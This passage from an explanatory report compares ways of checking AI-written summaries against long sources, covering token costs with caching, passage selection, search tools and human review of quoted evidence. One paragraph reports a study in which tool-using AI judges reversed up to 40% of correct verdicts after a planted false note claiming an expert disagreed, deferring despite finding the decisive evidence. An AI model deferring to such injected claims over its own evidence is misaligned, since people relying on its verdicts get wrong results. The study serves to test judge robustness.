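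With caching on Fable 5.2, storing the text costs 0.1 × $8 × 1.25 = $1.00, and reading it for the other 29 claims costs 29 × 0.1 × $0.20 = $0.58, for a total of $1.58. Storing the text for an hour raises the total to $2.18.

The table's costs exclude the claims, the instructions and the model's output. Output costs $40 per million tokens on Fable 5.2, so 500 tokens of reasoning per claim would add $0.60 to each row. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, which would lower the cost of a single prompt with all 30 claims to $0.40.

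Sending the full text again for each claim uses far more tokens than the other choices, and there is little reason to do it. Selecting passages uses more tokens than a single prompt here because five passages for each of 30 claims add up to 150,000 tokens. That is more than the whole source, so some passages must appear several times. With fewer than 20 claims, selection would use fewer tokens than the single prompt.

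Once the full text is cached, checking each further claim against it costs $0.02 on Fable 5.2, compared with $0.04 for five new passages. With 50 or more claims, the cached text is therefore cheaper than selecting passages. On Sonnet 5.5, the discount for cached text is smaller. Each further claim costs $0.02 with the cached text and $0.01 with passages, so selecting passages is cheaper for any number of claims.

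Selecting passages saves the most money when the source is very long. Putting a million-token source in a single prompt on Fable 5.2 would cost $8.00, if everything fitted in the window, while checking 30 claims against five passages each would still cost $1.20.

To use caching, the evaluator has to put the document before the claim in the prompt, because the service reuses only an unchanged beginning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also more accurate with that order in the LongNovel tests. The evaluator also has to send the prompts in quick succession. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* notes that the five minutes count from the start of a request, so the cache can expire before a slow request finishes.

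Putting all the claims in one prompt is the cheapest arrangement, and Han and colleagues' test showed no sign that it hurts performance. When GPT-5-mini was given whole documents, its F1 was higher with 20 claims per prompt than with one. This result comes from the same 87 claims, so it is weak evidence that grouping helps.

### Letting the model search the document

A model can also check a summary without having the source in its prompt. A program stores the document and gives the model tools to search it, open a page or run code on it. The model selects what to look at, reads the result, and then continues or stops. Recursive language models, described earlier, are one version of this.

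To check claim B, the model might search the council's report for "reopened", find 10 September, search for "closed", find 3 March, and work out the interval. Unlike an evaluator that selects passages in advance, it can use what it has just read to choose the next search. Claim F is harder, because searches for "complaint" and "visitors" could find nothing even if the report says that residents wrote angry letters. To be sure that no such passage exists, the model would have to read the whole document.

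Searching isn't necessarily cheap either. Suppose the model opens ten 1,000-token passages, one after another, to check one claim. Each request includes everything it has read so far, which adds up to 55,000 tokens, or $0.44 on Fable 5.2. Caching lowers the cost to about $0.11. Checking 30 claims separately would then cost about $3.30, roughly twice as much as using the cached full text. Searching makes more sense when the source doesn't fit in the context window, or when one or two searches can settle a claim.

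The tests of recursive language models measured counting, searching and question answering, so they don't show how well such a model would judge a summary. Studies of other judges also suggest caution, because having tools doesn't always keep a judge from being misled. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether AI agents had completed their tasks, and let them run code, query databases and inspect files. When the researchers added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, a judge reversed up to 40% of the verdicts it had previously got right.

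In most of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge found the decisive evidence, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. These were agent tasks, not summaries, but the same thing could happen when a small model screens claims before a larger one checks them. Withholding the small model's verdict from the larger one would be safer.

### Can a person inspect the verdict?

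An evaluator that checks claims against separate pieces of a document can show which piece led it to accept a claim. If the pieces were as short as Zhan and colleagues', a reviewer would read 15 sentences instead of a whole report, although a 1,000-token piece is still about 750 words. Zhan and colleagues' system already stores the supporting pieces, but it uses them to measure how much of the retrieved text the agent relied on.

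Knowing where the support lies also helps explain errors. When a cited document does not support a claim, Zhan and colleagues' system searches everything else the agent had retrieved. It counts the claim as wrongly cited if it finds support there, and as made up if it doesn't. For Salesforce's agent, 21% of claims had the wrong source and 11% were made up, compared with 7% and 15% for OpenAI's. The main problem is therefore citation for Salesforce's agent and unsupported material for OpenAI's.

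A whole-text evaluator can offer much the same if the prompt asks it to quote its evidence. A program can then search the source for the exact words to detect invented quotations, which takes very little computation. The program can also show the reviewer the surrounding paragraph, or several paragraphs for a claim like B that rests on two passages.

A genuine quotation may still be poor evidence. GPT-4o once judged a claim about a novel correctly but quoted a character's lie in support. Long inputs can also make some models worse at citing evidence. In the HELMET tests, Llama-3.1-70B lost most of its ability to cite on long inputs but much less of its ability to answer questions, while GPT-4o kept both.

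A system could use a second prompt to check whether the quoted passage alone supports the claim. This would catch many irrelevant quotations, but it would also reject some correct verdicts, because some quotations only support a claim when read in context. That was probably the problem when GPT-4-Turbo was given readers' quotations from novels. If a claim fails the second check, it is therefore better to send it to a person than to reject it.

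Neither arrangement can prove that a claim like F has no support by quoting a passage. An evaluator that selects passages can list the five it examined, and a reviewer can confirm that none of them mentions complaints, but other passages in the report might. A whole-text evaluator receives every page, but its verdict doesn't show whether it used them all. Liu and colleagues' verifier marks the unsupported words in the answer, so the reviewer knows what to look for but still has to search the document.
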